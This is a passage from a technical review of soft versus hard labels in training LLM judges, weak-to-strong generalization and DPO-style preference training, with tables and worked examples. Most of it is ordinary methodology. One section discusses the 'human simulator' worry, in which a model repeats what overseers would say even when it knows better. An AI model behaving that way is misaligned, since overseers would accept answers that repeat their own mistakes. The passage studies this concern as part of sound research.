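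| Trained on 50,000 prompts, one annotation each | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

Repeated sampling took a lot of compute and did poorly. Going from ten samples to 30 reduced Gemma's calibration error only from 0.140 to 0.137, because extra samples remove noise but not the judge's own errors. Rescaling fits a single number that makes all the token probabilities more or less extreme. It needs some annotated examples, but it gave Gemma a slightly lower calibration error than the best trained judge.

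Training also reduced bias from the order in which the answers appeared. When Li and colleagues swapped the two answers, Qwen's stated confidence favored the same answer only 49.6% of the time. After training on 50,000 prompts, this rose to 90.1%. On another set of 1,000 pairs, the trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority of three human experts 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, though this tested its verdicts rather than its probabilities.

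### More opinions or more items?

The last two rows of the table use the same budget of 50,000 annotations. The judge that saw more prompts did better on every measure, which Li and colleagues attribute to the variety of the prompts. But the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from having more prompts, because they also changed the training method. They trained one judge to write out the vote share for each of its 5,000 prompts, and the other by reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with a single verdict each, where the reward was one minus the Brier penalty. When they used a log-score reward on the same 50,000 prompts, calibration error was 0.114 for Gemma and 0.147 for Qwen, worse than with 5,000 prompts.

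There is a statistical reason to expect more items to help. Let τ² be the variance of the true vote share from item to item, and σ² the average variance of a single vote on a given item. If a developer buys N votes and puts m on each item, the estimate of the overall average has variance

(mτ² + σ²) / N.

With τ² = 0.05 and σ² = 0.2, this is 0.25/N for one vote per item and 0.70/N for ten. Extra votes on one item add no information about the others.

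*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found the same pattern when predicting how panels of annotators would label conversations. Spreading votes over more items beat concentrating them on fewer at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was statistically significant at 14. In one collection, the first additional vote on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.583 and the next by only 0.221.

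One vote per item can also be enough to correct a classifier's confidence. Tao and colleagues rescaled an image classifier's probabilities using 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10H. Calibration error against individual annotators' votes was 1.53% when they used one randomly chosen vote per photograph, 1.51% with all the votes, and 4.29% with the majority vote. But they were fitting only one number, and a whole network trained on single votes can memorize them, as in Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment.

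A developer still needs repeated votes to check a judge's probabilities item by item and to find out whether people disagree at all.

### Paying for a sincere answer

If tests will eventually show whether a program works, a developer can pay reviewers by Brier score, so that they expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe. Without an outcome to score against, developers mostly check for effort. Peterson and colleagues inserted an obvious photograph every 20 trials and excluded the 14 participants who got fewer than 75% of these right. Collins and colleagues showed two photographs twice to check for consistency, and offered a bonus that could raise pay from $8 to $9 an hour. They also asked participants how 100 other workers would answer, because earlier research had found that this encourages more representative responses.

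Another annotator's verdict can replace the missing outcome, but the reviewer then has reason to predict that verdict instead of reporting their own belief. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a program contains a subtle bug but expects only 30% of colleagues to notice it. If a proper scoring rule compares the report with a random colleague's verdict, the reviewer's best report is a 30% chance of a bug. That is useful when a developer wants to measure disagreement about condolence letters, but here it would hide the reviewer's 80% estimate, which is the most useful judgment available about the program.

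Preference questions often have no true answer to check against. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider having an expert inspect some of an annotator's choices, but the expert may have different tastes. They propose checking whether annotators agree with themselves instead. They also compare two ways of paying for good results on such checks. With a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, the developer falls short of the ideal outcome by an amount that shrinks like 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checked answers. If pay rises in proportion to the result, the shortfall shrinks like 1/n. Quadrupling the number of checked answers therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter with proportional pay, compared with slightly less than half with the fixed bonus.

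These payments reward care, which isn't the same as reporting confidence sincerely. An annotator who finds two answers equally good may choose a different one each time and fail a consistency check. On a graded form, the same annotator could pass by answering 0.5 twice, but someone who always exaggerates by the same amount could also pass.

Averaging gives annotators another reason to exaggerate. Liu and colleagues cite a model by Hao and Duan in which annotators misreport their preference probabilities to pull the combined judgment toward their own interests. For example, suppose two annotators report 0.4 and a third believes 0.6. If the third reports honestly, the average is 0.47. If the third reports 1.0, the average rises to 0.6, which matches the third annotator's belief. With a majority vote, the third annotator would gain nothing by exaggerating.

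### Calibration without a settled truth

The usual calibration test compares probabilities with outcomes. The condolence letters have no outcomes, so a developer has to choose a substitute. Tao and colleagues use the vote of a randomly chosen annotator, and show that the majority vote can be misleading. In a small simulation, annotators split 70 to 30 on some items, while the majority vote was always the same. Adjusting a classifier to fit the majority votes reduced its calibration error against those votes from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised its error against individual annotators' votes from 6.26% to 9.64%.

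In *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, Leznik (2026) compares a model's probabilities directly with the probabilities in the labels. If a radiologist is 70% confident that a scan shows cancer, the model should output 70%, whatever the biopsy finds. Leznik argues that ordinary calibration error is structurally wrong for such labels. In a simulation that thresholds each probability into a hard verdict, a perfect model's ordinary calibration error stays near 0.115 however large the sample. Leznik acknowledges that this error approaches zero if outcomes instead occur with the stated probabilities.

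But if only half of the scans that the radiologist rates at 70% turn out to be malignant, a model that copies the 70% still gets a perfect score under Leznik's measure. A developer can use the measure to check how faithfully a model reproduces an overseer's beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are right.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker predictor can correct a stronger one even when nobody can check the truth, provided the weaker one is calibrated. In the paper's example, the stronger model gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling in half of all cases and a 70% chance in the other half, an average of 40%. The weaker predictor always gives 50%. Since it is calibrated, the true average must be 50%, and the smallest correction that brings the stronger model to that average raises its predictions to 20% and 80%. This lowers the expected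 Brier penalty by 0.01, however the true rate differs between the two halves.

Kong and colleagues tested the method on three families of language models. They used the original models to correct the instruction-tuned versions, which tend to be more accurate but overconfident. Calibration error fell by more than 40% on common benchmarks.

Even a reviewer who gives every program a 60% chance of working, without opening the files, could help show that a stronger model is overconfident on average. If the reviewer's 60% is calibrated and the model's average confidence in the same programs is 80%, the model's average is 20 points too high. But to know that the 60% is calibrated, the developer needs at least some programs whose correctness somebody has established.

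## Soft labels from a weaker supervisor

A weak supervisor gives a stronger model some wrong labels, and the developer usually can't tell which ones they are. The argument that soft labels help with this has three premises:

- The supervisor makes most of its mistakes on items where it is unsure.
- On those items, a soft label pulls the student less than a hard label would.
- The student fills the gap with what it already knows.

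If all of this is true, the student learns the task from the supervisor's high-confidence labels and relies on its own knowledge elsewhere.

### Where the mistakes are

If a supervisor is calibrated, its mistakes should be concentrated among the labels it is unsure of. Suppose a calibrated reviewer is 95% sure that each of 500 programs works and 60% sure about each of another 500. About 25 programs in the first group and 200 in the second will be broken, so about 89% of the reviewer's mistakes will be in the second group. Burns and colleagues found that their small models' labels were typically well calibrated, so this assumption probably held on average in their experiments.

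They also tried training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. One likely reason is that discarding uncertain labels also discards most of the data and nearly all the hard examples. In a separate test with true labels and training sets of equal size, students generally became more accurate as the sets included harder examples, although large students often did well when trained only on easy ones. More recent filters, such as the one in *Trust Functions*, use the supervisor's internal representations instead of its stated confidence to predict which labels are correct.

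Calibration only describes averages, though. Suppose the reviewer is 95% sure that each of 1,000 programs works, and 50 turn out to be broken. The reviewer is perfectly calibrated. But if the broken programs are exactly the 50 that handle time zones, the reviewer is confidently wrong about every one of those programs. A soft label of 0.95 is almost a hard label, so it offers no protection here, and the student can learn the mistake as one simple rule.

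Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show mathematically why this kind of mistake matters so much. For a simple class of linear students trained with squared error, the student's error is

A + (the part of the supervisor's squared error that the student can represent),

where A is the error the student would have after training on true labels. The student filters out the rest of the supervisor's error. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The only difference is whether the supervisors' largest error is something the student can represent. A more capable student can represent more of the truth, which lowers A, but it may also be able to represent more of the supervisor's mistakes.

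Li and Cai also prove that developers can't always tell which situation they are in from unlabeled data, even with an unlimited amount. In one pair of cases, the supervisors' labels and the resulting students are the same in both cases, but training on the first supervisor's labels reduces error in one and increases it in the other. Developers need some true labels to tell the two cases apart. Their results don't cover the nonlinear fine-tuning that developers normally use on language models.

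### How strongly a soft label pulls

With cross-entropy loss, each training step pushes the student's log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), by an amount proportional to t − q, where t is the target and q is the student's probability that a program is correct. If q = 0.5, then t − q is 0.1 for a soft label of 0.6 and 0.5 for a hard "correct", so the soft label pushes one-fifth as much.

But the argument for soft labels assumes that the student often has its own estimate of the correct label. Suppose the reviewer is 60% sure that each of two programs works, while the student gives the working one a probability of 0.95 and the broken one 0.05. The table shows the initial push on each program under four training methods.

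| Training method | Push on the working program | Push on the broken program | How fast the gap between them closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label of 0.6 | −0.35 | +0.55 | 0.90 |
| Hard "correct" | +0.05 | +0.95 | 0.90 |
| Hard "correct" with a weight of 0.2 | +0.01 | +0.19 | 0.18 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0.00 |

The soft label weakens the push toward the mistake, but it also lowers the student's rating of a correct answer that the hard label would have left almost unchanged. The student loses its ability to tell the two programs apart equally fast under either label, because the target cancels out when one push is subtracted from the other. The soft label removes the extra push toward "correct" that a hard label gives both programs.

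Weighting a hard verdict by the reviewer's confidence is much closer to what the premise describes. The weight of 0.2 is the factor 2p − 1 from the preference method described earlier, and with it the student loses its knowledge a fifth as fast.

Reverse cross-entropy swaps the roles of the supervisor's probability p and the student's probability q, which gives the loss −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]. This loss is lowest when the student is certain of whichever answer the supervisor rates more likely, so the supervisor's confidence only affects how strongly training pushes the student toward that answer. The push on the student's log-odds is q(1 − q) log(p/(1 − p)), which is tiny when the student is already confident. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that this loss is less sensitive to the supervisor's uncertainty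 than ordinary cross-entropy, and that adding it to training consistently improved students. Their analysis also suggests that making the student's predictions more confident can help it surpass its supervisor. Both findings suggest that a student may benefit from training on its supervisor's graded confidence without becoming equally uncertain.

### What the student already knows

In 2023, Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest with about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. Their results with plain training on weak labels varied greatly between tasks.

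| Task | Weak labels | Performance gap recovered (PGR) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Soft | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Hard (the supervisor's most likely move) | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student |
| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT answers | Soft | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

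The preference task, which is the reward modeling step of RLHF, had the worst results even though it used soft labels. The tasks differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of soft labels, but it does show that soft labels alone are not enough to ensure good results.

Burns and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how readily the student can draw on relevant knowledge. To test this, they first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. This raised PGR on the preference task by roughly 10 to 20 points.

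The language tasks may have been unusually easy in this respect, because the students had probably read similar questions and answers during pretraining. Burns and colleagues therefore ran a test on photographs, using students that had learned from images without labels. The supervisor, an older image classifier called AlexNet, was 56.6% accurate. The best student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on true labels, so it recovered about 42% of the gap. A student can evidently use knowledge that it didn't learn from words.

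EleutherAI interprets these results in Bayesian terms. In this account, the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, because those habits produced them. The student surpasses its supervisor because it starts with a stronger prior for the truth, but each additional label moves it toward imitating the supervisor.

### Learning the supervisor instead of the task

A student can fit a reviewer's labels by learning to judge whether a program works or by learning to predict what the reviewer will say. Both strategies fit the labels where the reviewer is right, but only the second also fits the reviewer's mistakes. Burns and colleagues connect this to work by Christiano and colleagues on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Christiano and colleagues worried that training on human judgments could produce a "human simulator",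 a model that says what a human would say even when it knows better, so that its overseers would accept answers that repeat their own mistakes.

Soft labels could make this worse, partly because they let a student copy a teacher from fewer examples, as Zhao and Zhu showed. They also reward the student for predicting the reviewer in more cases. With hard labels, predicting the reviewer helps only where the reviewer makes a mistake, but with soft labels it helps wherever the reviewer is unsure, since a student that is rightly 95% confident doesn't match a target of 0.6.

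However, soft labels can reduce the total penalty for being truthful. Suppose the calibrated reviewer is again 60% sure about each of 100 programs, and exactly 60 work. One student, the truthful one, gives the right answer every time with 95% confidence. Another, the simulator, predicts the reviewer's labels perfectly. The table shows how much more cross-entropy loss the truthful student receives than the simulator, using natural logarithms.

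| Label | On the 60 working programs | On the 40 broken programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard "correct" for every program | 3 | 120 | 123 |
| Soft label of 0.6 for every program | 33 | 46 | 79 |

Soft labels penalize the truthful student about eleven times as much as hard labels do on the working programs, but about a third less overall. They therefore make simulating the reviewer easier to learn but reduce the reward for it. That reduction disappears when the reviewer is confidently wrong, because the soft labels are then nearly the same as hard ones.

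Experiments confirm that label errors do more harm when students can easily copy them. Burns and colleagues created several sets of hard labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of errors. When they flipped labels at random, the student could average out the errors and became much more accurate than its labels. The student barely improved on a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own features, whose errors it could copy exactly. In another test, they flipped the labels of the longest questions, and students learned these errors much faster than those of an ordinary weak model.

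In the most extreme version, every question included the supervisor's verdict, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student only had to repeat what it read. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. This is a reason to be cautious about giving a model its overseer's judgment as text during training, whether as a verdict or a probability.

The ordinary experiments look more encouraging, because larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. But Burns and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to human overseers, because pretraining gives a large language model a lot of practice at predicting what people say and little at predicting a small model's errors.

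### Copying increases with training

Even in these experiments, students increasingly copied their supervisors as training went on. On the language tasks, PGR at the best moment in training was about 15 points higher than at the end. A developer would need true labels to identify that moment. Burns and colleagues note that plain training with unlimited data should produce perfect imitation. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly concludes that, in its own theoretical framework, training on weak labels does not converge to the truth.

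Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student's error differs from its supervisor's by at most a constant times √d. Here d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the supervisor's probabilities and the student's, a measure of disagreement that is zero when they match exactly. A student therefore can't improve a lot on its supervisor unless its probabilities differ from the supervisor's, and training on soft labels discourages this difference by minimizing d.

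They prove a similar result for calibration. For yes-or-no questions, it amounts to

|student's calibration error − supervisor's calibration error| ≤ √(1 − e^(−d)).

If d is 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.10, so a supervisor with a calibration error of 0.05 could have a student with any error from 0 to 0.15. If d is 0.0001, the right-hand side is about 0.01, and the student must have nearly the same calibration error as its supervisor. The bound therefore guarantees similar calibration only when the student copies the supervisor almost exactly.

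Yao and colleagues trained small language models to tell harmless answers from harmful ones, using soft labels from even smaller models. Longer training brought the students closer to their supervisors, which made them less accurate but better calibrated. Calibration improved because the smallest models happened to be the best calibrated. The largest student, GPT-2-XL, eventually fell below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%. A developer who checked only calibration would have concluded that the extra training was helping.

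### Mixing in the student's own answer

Burns and colleagues tried to limit imitation with an auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own predictions. At each step, they convert the student's current probability q into a hard answer h, which is 1 if q is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. They set the threshold so that half of the examples in each batch count as positive, which matches the balance of their datasets. With L(t, q) standing for cross-entropy as before, the new loss is

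(1 − α) L(p, q) + α L(h, q),

where p is the supervisor's soft label and α is the weight on the student's own answer. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, this equals

L((1 − α)p + αh, q).

The method is therefore ordinary training on a target that mixes the supervisor's soft label with the student's own hard label. Burns and colleagues raise α, the weight on the student's label, from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others over the first fifth of training.

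Suppose the reviewer is 60% sure that a program works, but the student gives it a 10% chance. With a threshold of 0.5, h is 0. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15, so training leaves the student close to its original view. If the student had given the program a 90% chance, h would be 1 and the target would be 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.90.

The soft label matters most while α is still small. The next table compares the targets produced by the reviewer's soft label and by a hard "correct".

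| Student's probability | Soft label, α = 0.25 | Hard label, α = 0.25 | Soft label, α = 0.75 | Hard label, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

When the student disagrees with the reviewer, a 60% soft label allows the target to fall below one half once α exceeds one sixth. With a hard label, α must exceed one half, and by then training may already have brought the student into agreement with the reviewer. For the smaller students, α never exceeds one half, so a hard label always keeps the target at or above one half.

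The mixed target makes the student more confident whether or not it is right. If the student gives a correct program a 45% chance of working, h is 0 and the target again becomes 0.15, so training turns a slight leaning into a confident mistake. The method should therefore help when the student's leanings are more accurate than the supervisor's labels and do harm otherwise.

On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students and failed to help on some datasets. Most of the improvement came from the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But when Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's verdict in the question, even students trained with the confidence loss recovered only about 5% of the gap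 on average.

EleutherAI replicated the language tasks using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. Students outperformed their supervisors on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, but a test of the average improvement gave p = .135. If the loss made no difference and the datasets were independent, 16 or more wins would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The weaker average result suggests that some of the five defeats were large. EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues had found little benefit for models of about this size, so the replication doesn't contradict their large gains with bigger students.

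Hardening the student's answer may be important. EleutherAI tried mixing in the student's probability without hardening it first, and found no convincing improvement over cross-entropy. Burns and colleagues tried a more principled mixture, in which they multiplied the two probabilities for each answer and rescaled the results to sum to one. If the reviewer says 0.6 and the student says 0.1, this gives

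(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14.

This is how Bayes' rule would combine two independent estimates when there is no prior reason to favor either answer. The method needs a soft label, because a hard "correct" from the reviewer would make the result 1 whatever probability the student assigned. In early experiments, the method beat plain training on two language tasks but did worse than the main confidence loss.

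### Several supervisors

A developer can also reduce errors in supervision by using several supervisors that make different mistakes. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used five small language models to train Qwen-7B to recognize correct answers to science questions. Any two of the small models agreed on roughly three quarters of the questions.

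The simplest approach is to average the losses from the five sets of labels, which is the same as training on the average label. But the average doesn't distinguish five supervisors who are all unsure from five who disagree. Cui and colleagues' Bayesian method therefore has the student output two numbers for each question, which describe a distribution over possible probabilities. Outputs of 6 and 4 give a 60% chance that an answer is correct, as do 60 and 40, but the larger numbers indicate much more confidence in that figure. Cui and colleagues compared their method with averaging and with FlyingSquid, an existing method that estimates each supervisor's accuracy from how often the supervisors agree.

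| Method with five supervisors | PGR without the confidence loss | PGR with the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.641 | 0.754 |
| FlyingSquid | 0.643 | 0.768 |
| Bayesian method | 0.627 | 0.828 |

The Bayesian method helped only when combined with the confidence loss. The main term of the Bayesian loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the average probability, so it can't determine how certain the student should be of that probability. A separate penalty has to do that, by pushing the student toward complete uncertainty when its prediction conflicts with a label.

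On a second task, extracting details such as restaurant names from users' requests, the confidence loss lowered PGR from 0.606 to 0.328 with averaging but raised it from 0.627 to 0.668 with the Bayesian method. Each result is an average of only three runs, and on this task the Bayesian scores varied by about 0.17 between runs.

### Two possible answers or many

The value of a soft label may depend on the number of possible answers. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) analyzed a linear student that can copy its supervisor perfectly. They proved that the student can still approach perfect accuracy when its supervisor is barely better than guessing, if it gets enough weak labels and the true pattern stands out more clearly in the student's features than in the supervisor's.

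Their proofs use hard labels. For yes-or-no questions, they remark that using the supervisor's real-valued scores instead would change only constants. These constants don't affect whether the student eventually succeeds, but they could matter with limited data. In their model, the student's accuracy is 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π, where λ is the ratio of useful signal to noise in what the student has learned. If using scores doubled λ from 1 to 2, for example, accuracy would rise from 75% to about 85%.

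When a question has many possible answers, a hard label that names one gives very little information about each of the others. Wu and Sahai argue that a student can do better with weak labels that mark every answer that fits than with the same number of true labels that each name one answer. They take this as support for using the supervisor's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, when available. But the richer labels in their analysis are still sets of yes-or-no verdicts, so the argument extends to logits only by analogy. It would favor soft labels more for choosing among dozens of chess moves than for judging whether a program works.

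### The missing comparison

Few, if any, published weak-to-strong experiments change only whether the labels are soft or hard. A simple test would keep the supervisor, student and items fixed and compare training on the supervisor's probabilities, on labels sampled from them, and on thresholded labels, each with and without the confidence loss. It would be most informative if the items included some that the supervisor gets confidently wrong. EleutherAI's models are small enough that this would take fairly little compute.

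The closest evidence comes from ordinary classifiers. *Learning with Confidence* (de Vries and Thierens, 2024) compared hard and soft labels while keeping the underlying classifiers the same. Soft labels consistently gave better results on synthetic data with clean labels. On a real dataset with confidence scores, they only matched hard labels at predicting the recorded answers, but gave more accurate confidence estimates. *Learning From Biased Soft Labels* (2023) shows that even heavily biased soft labels can produce a good student model under certain conditions, though students got worse as the bias grew.

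Some evidence favors using both kinds of label. *Hard Labels In!* (2025) studies dataset distillation, which compresses a large set of training images into a much smaller one. Students did best when they trained on soft labels, then hard labels, then soft labels again. Like the confidence loss, this method doesn't rely on soft labels alone, but the students here learned from a capable teacher rather than a weak one.

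The AI agents in the experiment by Wen and colleagues also often used soft labels, usually after correcting them. One of their methods estimated each weak label's reliability from clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model agreed. It then used Bayes' rule to combine the label with the strong model's own leaning and trained on the resulting probability, reaching a PGR of 0.78. Another method, which reached 0.75, selected examples partly by the supervisor's confidence but scored labels near 0.11 or 0.89 highest. It treated less certain labels as noise and, to guard against confident mistakes, more certain ones as possible shortcuts.

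The agents could check their test scores as often as they liked, so these figures may be inflated. When Wen and colleagues tried the Bayes' rule method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They think the strong model's leanings, as measured, were too weak to correct the labels.

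## Graded preferences in RLHF

RLHF annotators usually compare two answers instead of judging one. Suppose a model writes two versions of the database program, A and B, and a reviewer is 70% sure that A is better. Developers normally train on such comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula σ(r₁ − r₂) from the first section.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same formula without a separate reward model. It scores an answer y to a prompt x by how much more likely the policy π is to write it than π_ref, a frozen copy of the policy from before training:

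score(y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Let h be A's score minus B's. The policy's implied preference for A is then q = σ(h), and a hard label in favor of A gives the loss −log q.

When training starts, π and π_ref are identical, so h is 0 and q is 0.5 for every pair. The loss keeps falling as h grows and never reaches a minimum, so training keeps widening the gap between the answers, even if the annotator could barely choose. With β = 0.1, a common setting, reaching q = 0.7 requires the odds of writing A over B to rise by a factor of (7/3)¹⁰, about 4,800. Reaching 0.95 requires a factor of about six trillion. Spread over 50 tokens, these are factors of only about 1.2 and 1.8 per token. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that using one β for all the data assumes that every annotation reflects the same confidence.

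### Three ways to use a 70% preference

*Conservative DPO* matches the probability. It uses p as a soft label with the usual cross-entropy loss, which is smallest at q = p.

*Geometric DPO* keeps the hard label but multiplies the gap by 2p − 1, which gives the loss −log σ((2p − 1)h). The name comes from the derivation, which replaces each answer's probability with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities. The pushes on h are

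- hard label: 1 − q
- conservative: p − q
- geometric: (2p − 1)(1 − q′), where q′ = σ((2p − 1)h).

A positive push makes the policy favor A more strongly.

| Policy's preference q | Reviewer's probability p | Hard label for A | Conservative | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

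The two graded methods push equally hard at first, because p − 0.5 equals (2p − 1) × 0.5. They diverge once the policy favors one response. Conservative DPO pushes back when q exceeds 0.7, while geometric DPO keeps pushing toward certainty. Once q passes about 0.87, geometric DPO pushes harder than a hard label would at the same β, because q′ rises more slowly than q. Scaling therefore slows the growth of the gap at first but doesn't limit it.

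The last row shows two interpretations of an even split. Conservative DPO enforces a tie, pulling the policy back until it favors A no more than it did before training. Under geometric DPO, the pair has no effect on the policy. If the 0.5 comes from annotators who split over two condolence letters, enforcing the tie keeps the policy from favoring a letter that half of them dislike. If it comes from a reviewer who can't tell which program works, the policy's 80% preference may reflect knowledge that the reviewer lacks, and enforcing the tie would erase it.

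A third option is to require a larger score gap for stronger preferences. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, trained reward models this way, using the loss −log σ(r_c − r_r − m). Here r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and the margin m grows with the annotator's stated strength of preference. In an example from Lambert, an annotator rates one answer 5 and the other 2, so the margin is 3. If the current score gap is 1.39, which corresponds to q = 0.8, the push to widen it is 0.83 with this margin and 0.20 without it.

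A margin can only increase how strongly a hard label pushes the two responses' scores apart. Even with a margin of zero, a slight preference still pushes them apart without limit, so this method emphasizes strong preferences but doesn't treat weak ones as uncertain.

### Matching against scaling

Furuta and colleagues introduced and tested geometric DPO in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*. They got their soft labels from PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, rather than from people. The model compared each pair of answers, and they calculated the soft label p from the probabilities it gave to "(1)" and "(2)", averaged over both orders of the answers. They rounded the same probabilities to get the hard labels.

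They trained PaLM 2-XS, a smaller model, on summaries of Reddit posts (about 93,000 pairs), helpful conversations (44,000), harmless conversations (42,000) and plans for everyday goals such as seeing a movie (60,000). Most labels in the existing Reddit and helpfulness datasets were close to 0.5 or 1, so they paired the preferred answers with new ones from PaLM 2-L to get more labels in between. They also made two smaller versions of the plans dataset. "Skewed" left out every pair with a probability of 0.8 or more, and "stairs" had fewer pairs as confidence rose.

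PaLM 2-L then judged how often each policy's answers beat reference answers that PaLM 2-L had written.

| Dataset | Hard labels | Conservative | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful conversations | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless conversations | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plans, stairs | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

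Geometric DPO beat hard labels by 1.5 to 2.7 points. Conservative DPO used the same soft labels but did worse than hard labels on five of the six datasets, and 16 points worse on the skewed plans. On the main plans dataset, the win rates against plans written by GPT-4 were 66.2% with hard labels, 35.7% with conservative DPO and 72.4% with geometric DPO.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Furuta and colleagues ran each setting once, and they used PaLM 2-L to label the training data, help select the final checkpoints and judge the results. Its judgments matched those of human judges on 81.3% of 861 plan comparisons. Except on the Reddit data, geometric DPO used β = 0.3, while hard-label DPO and conservative DPO used 0.1. That value may be fair to hard labels, which did best at 0.1 in a search on the plans, but Furuta and colleagues reused it for conservative DPO.

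Matching also did less badly with IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one. With IPO, matching beat hard labels on two of the six datasets. On one of these, harmless conversations, the win rates were 80.4% with hard labels, 81.9% with matching and 87.2% with scaling.

Geometric DPO didn't make training more robust to wrong labels. When Furuta and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels on the plans, its win rate fell by 4.4 points, compared with 3.6 for training on hard labels, though it kept a small lead.

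### Why matching can produce worse answers

Furuta and colleagues used a bandit problem to explain the poor results with matching. In this toy task, a policy chooses one of 100 actions. The reward changed linearly from action to action, and the 500,000 training examples clustered around actions 20 and 70. They labeled preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, trained a reward function with each loss, and calculated the resulting policies. Conservative DPO fitted the data accurately, but its policy's most likely action was in a low-reward region. Hard labels and geometric DPO moved probability to a high-reward region.

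Suppose a policy initially writes a mediocre answer 80% of the time and a better one 20% of the time, and 70% of people prefer the better one. If β = 1, matching that preference multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7/3, which raises its probability from 20% to only 37%. A developer who always takes the policy's most likely answer would still get the mediocre one. Training on a hard label would keep raising the better answer's probability until it became the most likely one.

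However, 37% is the optimum of the RLHF objective when the penalty for departing from the original policy is that strong. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the same 70% preference would raise the better answer's probability above 99.9%. Exaggerating people's preferences can overcome a policy's initial bias toward worse answers, but a developer could also lower β and keep the preferences accurate.

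Matching did better when Furuta and colleagues used the policies as judges, reading q as a prediction of which plan PaLM 2-L would prefer. The hard-label policy was 94.0% accurate on pairs like those in training, but its accuracy fell to 61.6% on pairs that included plans by GPT-4 and 66.3% on pairs that included plans by GPT-3.5. Conservative DPO was the most accurate on average, even though its policy wrote the worst plans. This suggests that matching is better suited to training reward models, which only have to judge, than to training policies directly.

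### Ties and intermediate ratings

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested matching on reward models in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They suggest defining verbal ratings numerically in the annotators' instructions, so that "slightly better" would mean that 75% of people prefer the first answer. The reward model then trains on 0.75 as a soft label. Their theory assumes that the ratings are right on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer an answer and the only choices are "better", "same" and "worse", 60% of annotators should choose "better" and 40% "same", since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

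In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used simulated annotators that met this condition. A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied a probability for each pair, which they either left unchanged or randomly rounded to one of five, three or two levels. They then trained two small reward models on the resulting labels and tested them on RewardBench, a separate set of comparisons.

| Feedback | Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy | Gemma 2 2B, accuracy |
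|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Two levels (hard labels) | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Adding a single "same" option gave about two-thirds of the benefit of the exact probability for Llama and three-quarters for Gemma. On new pairs from the training dataset, all differences were below one percentage point.

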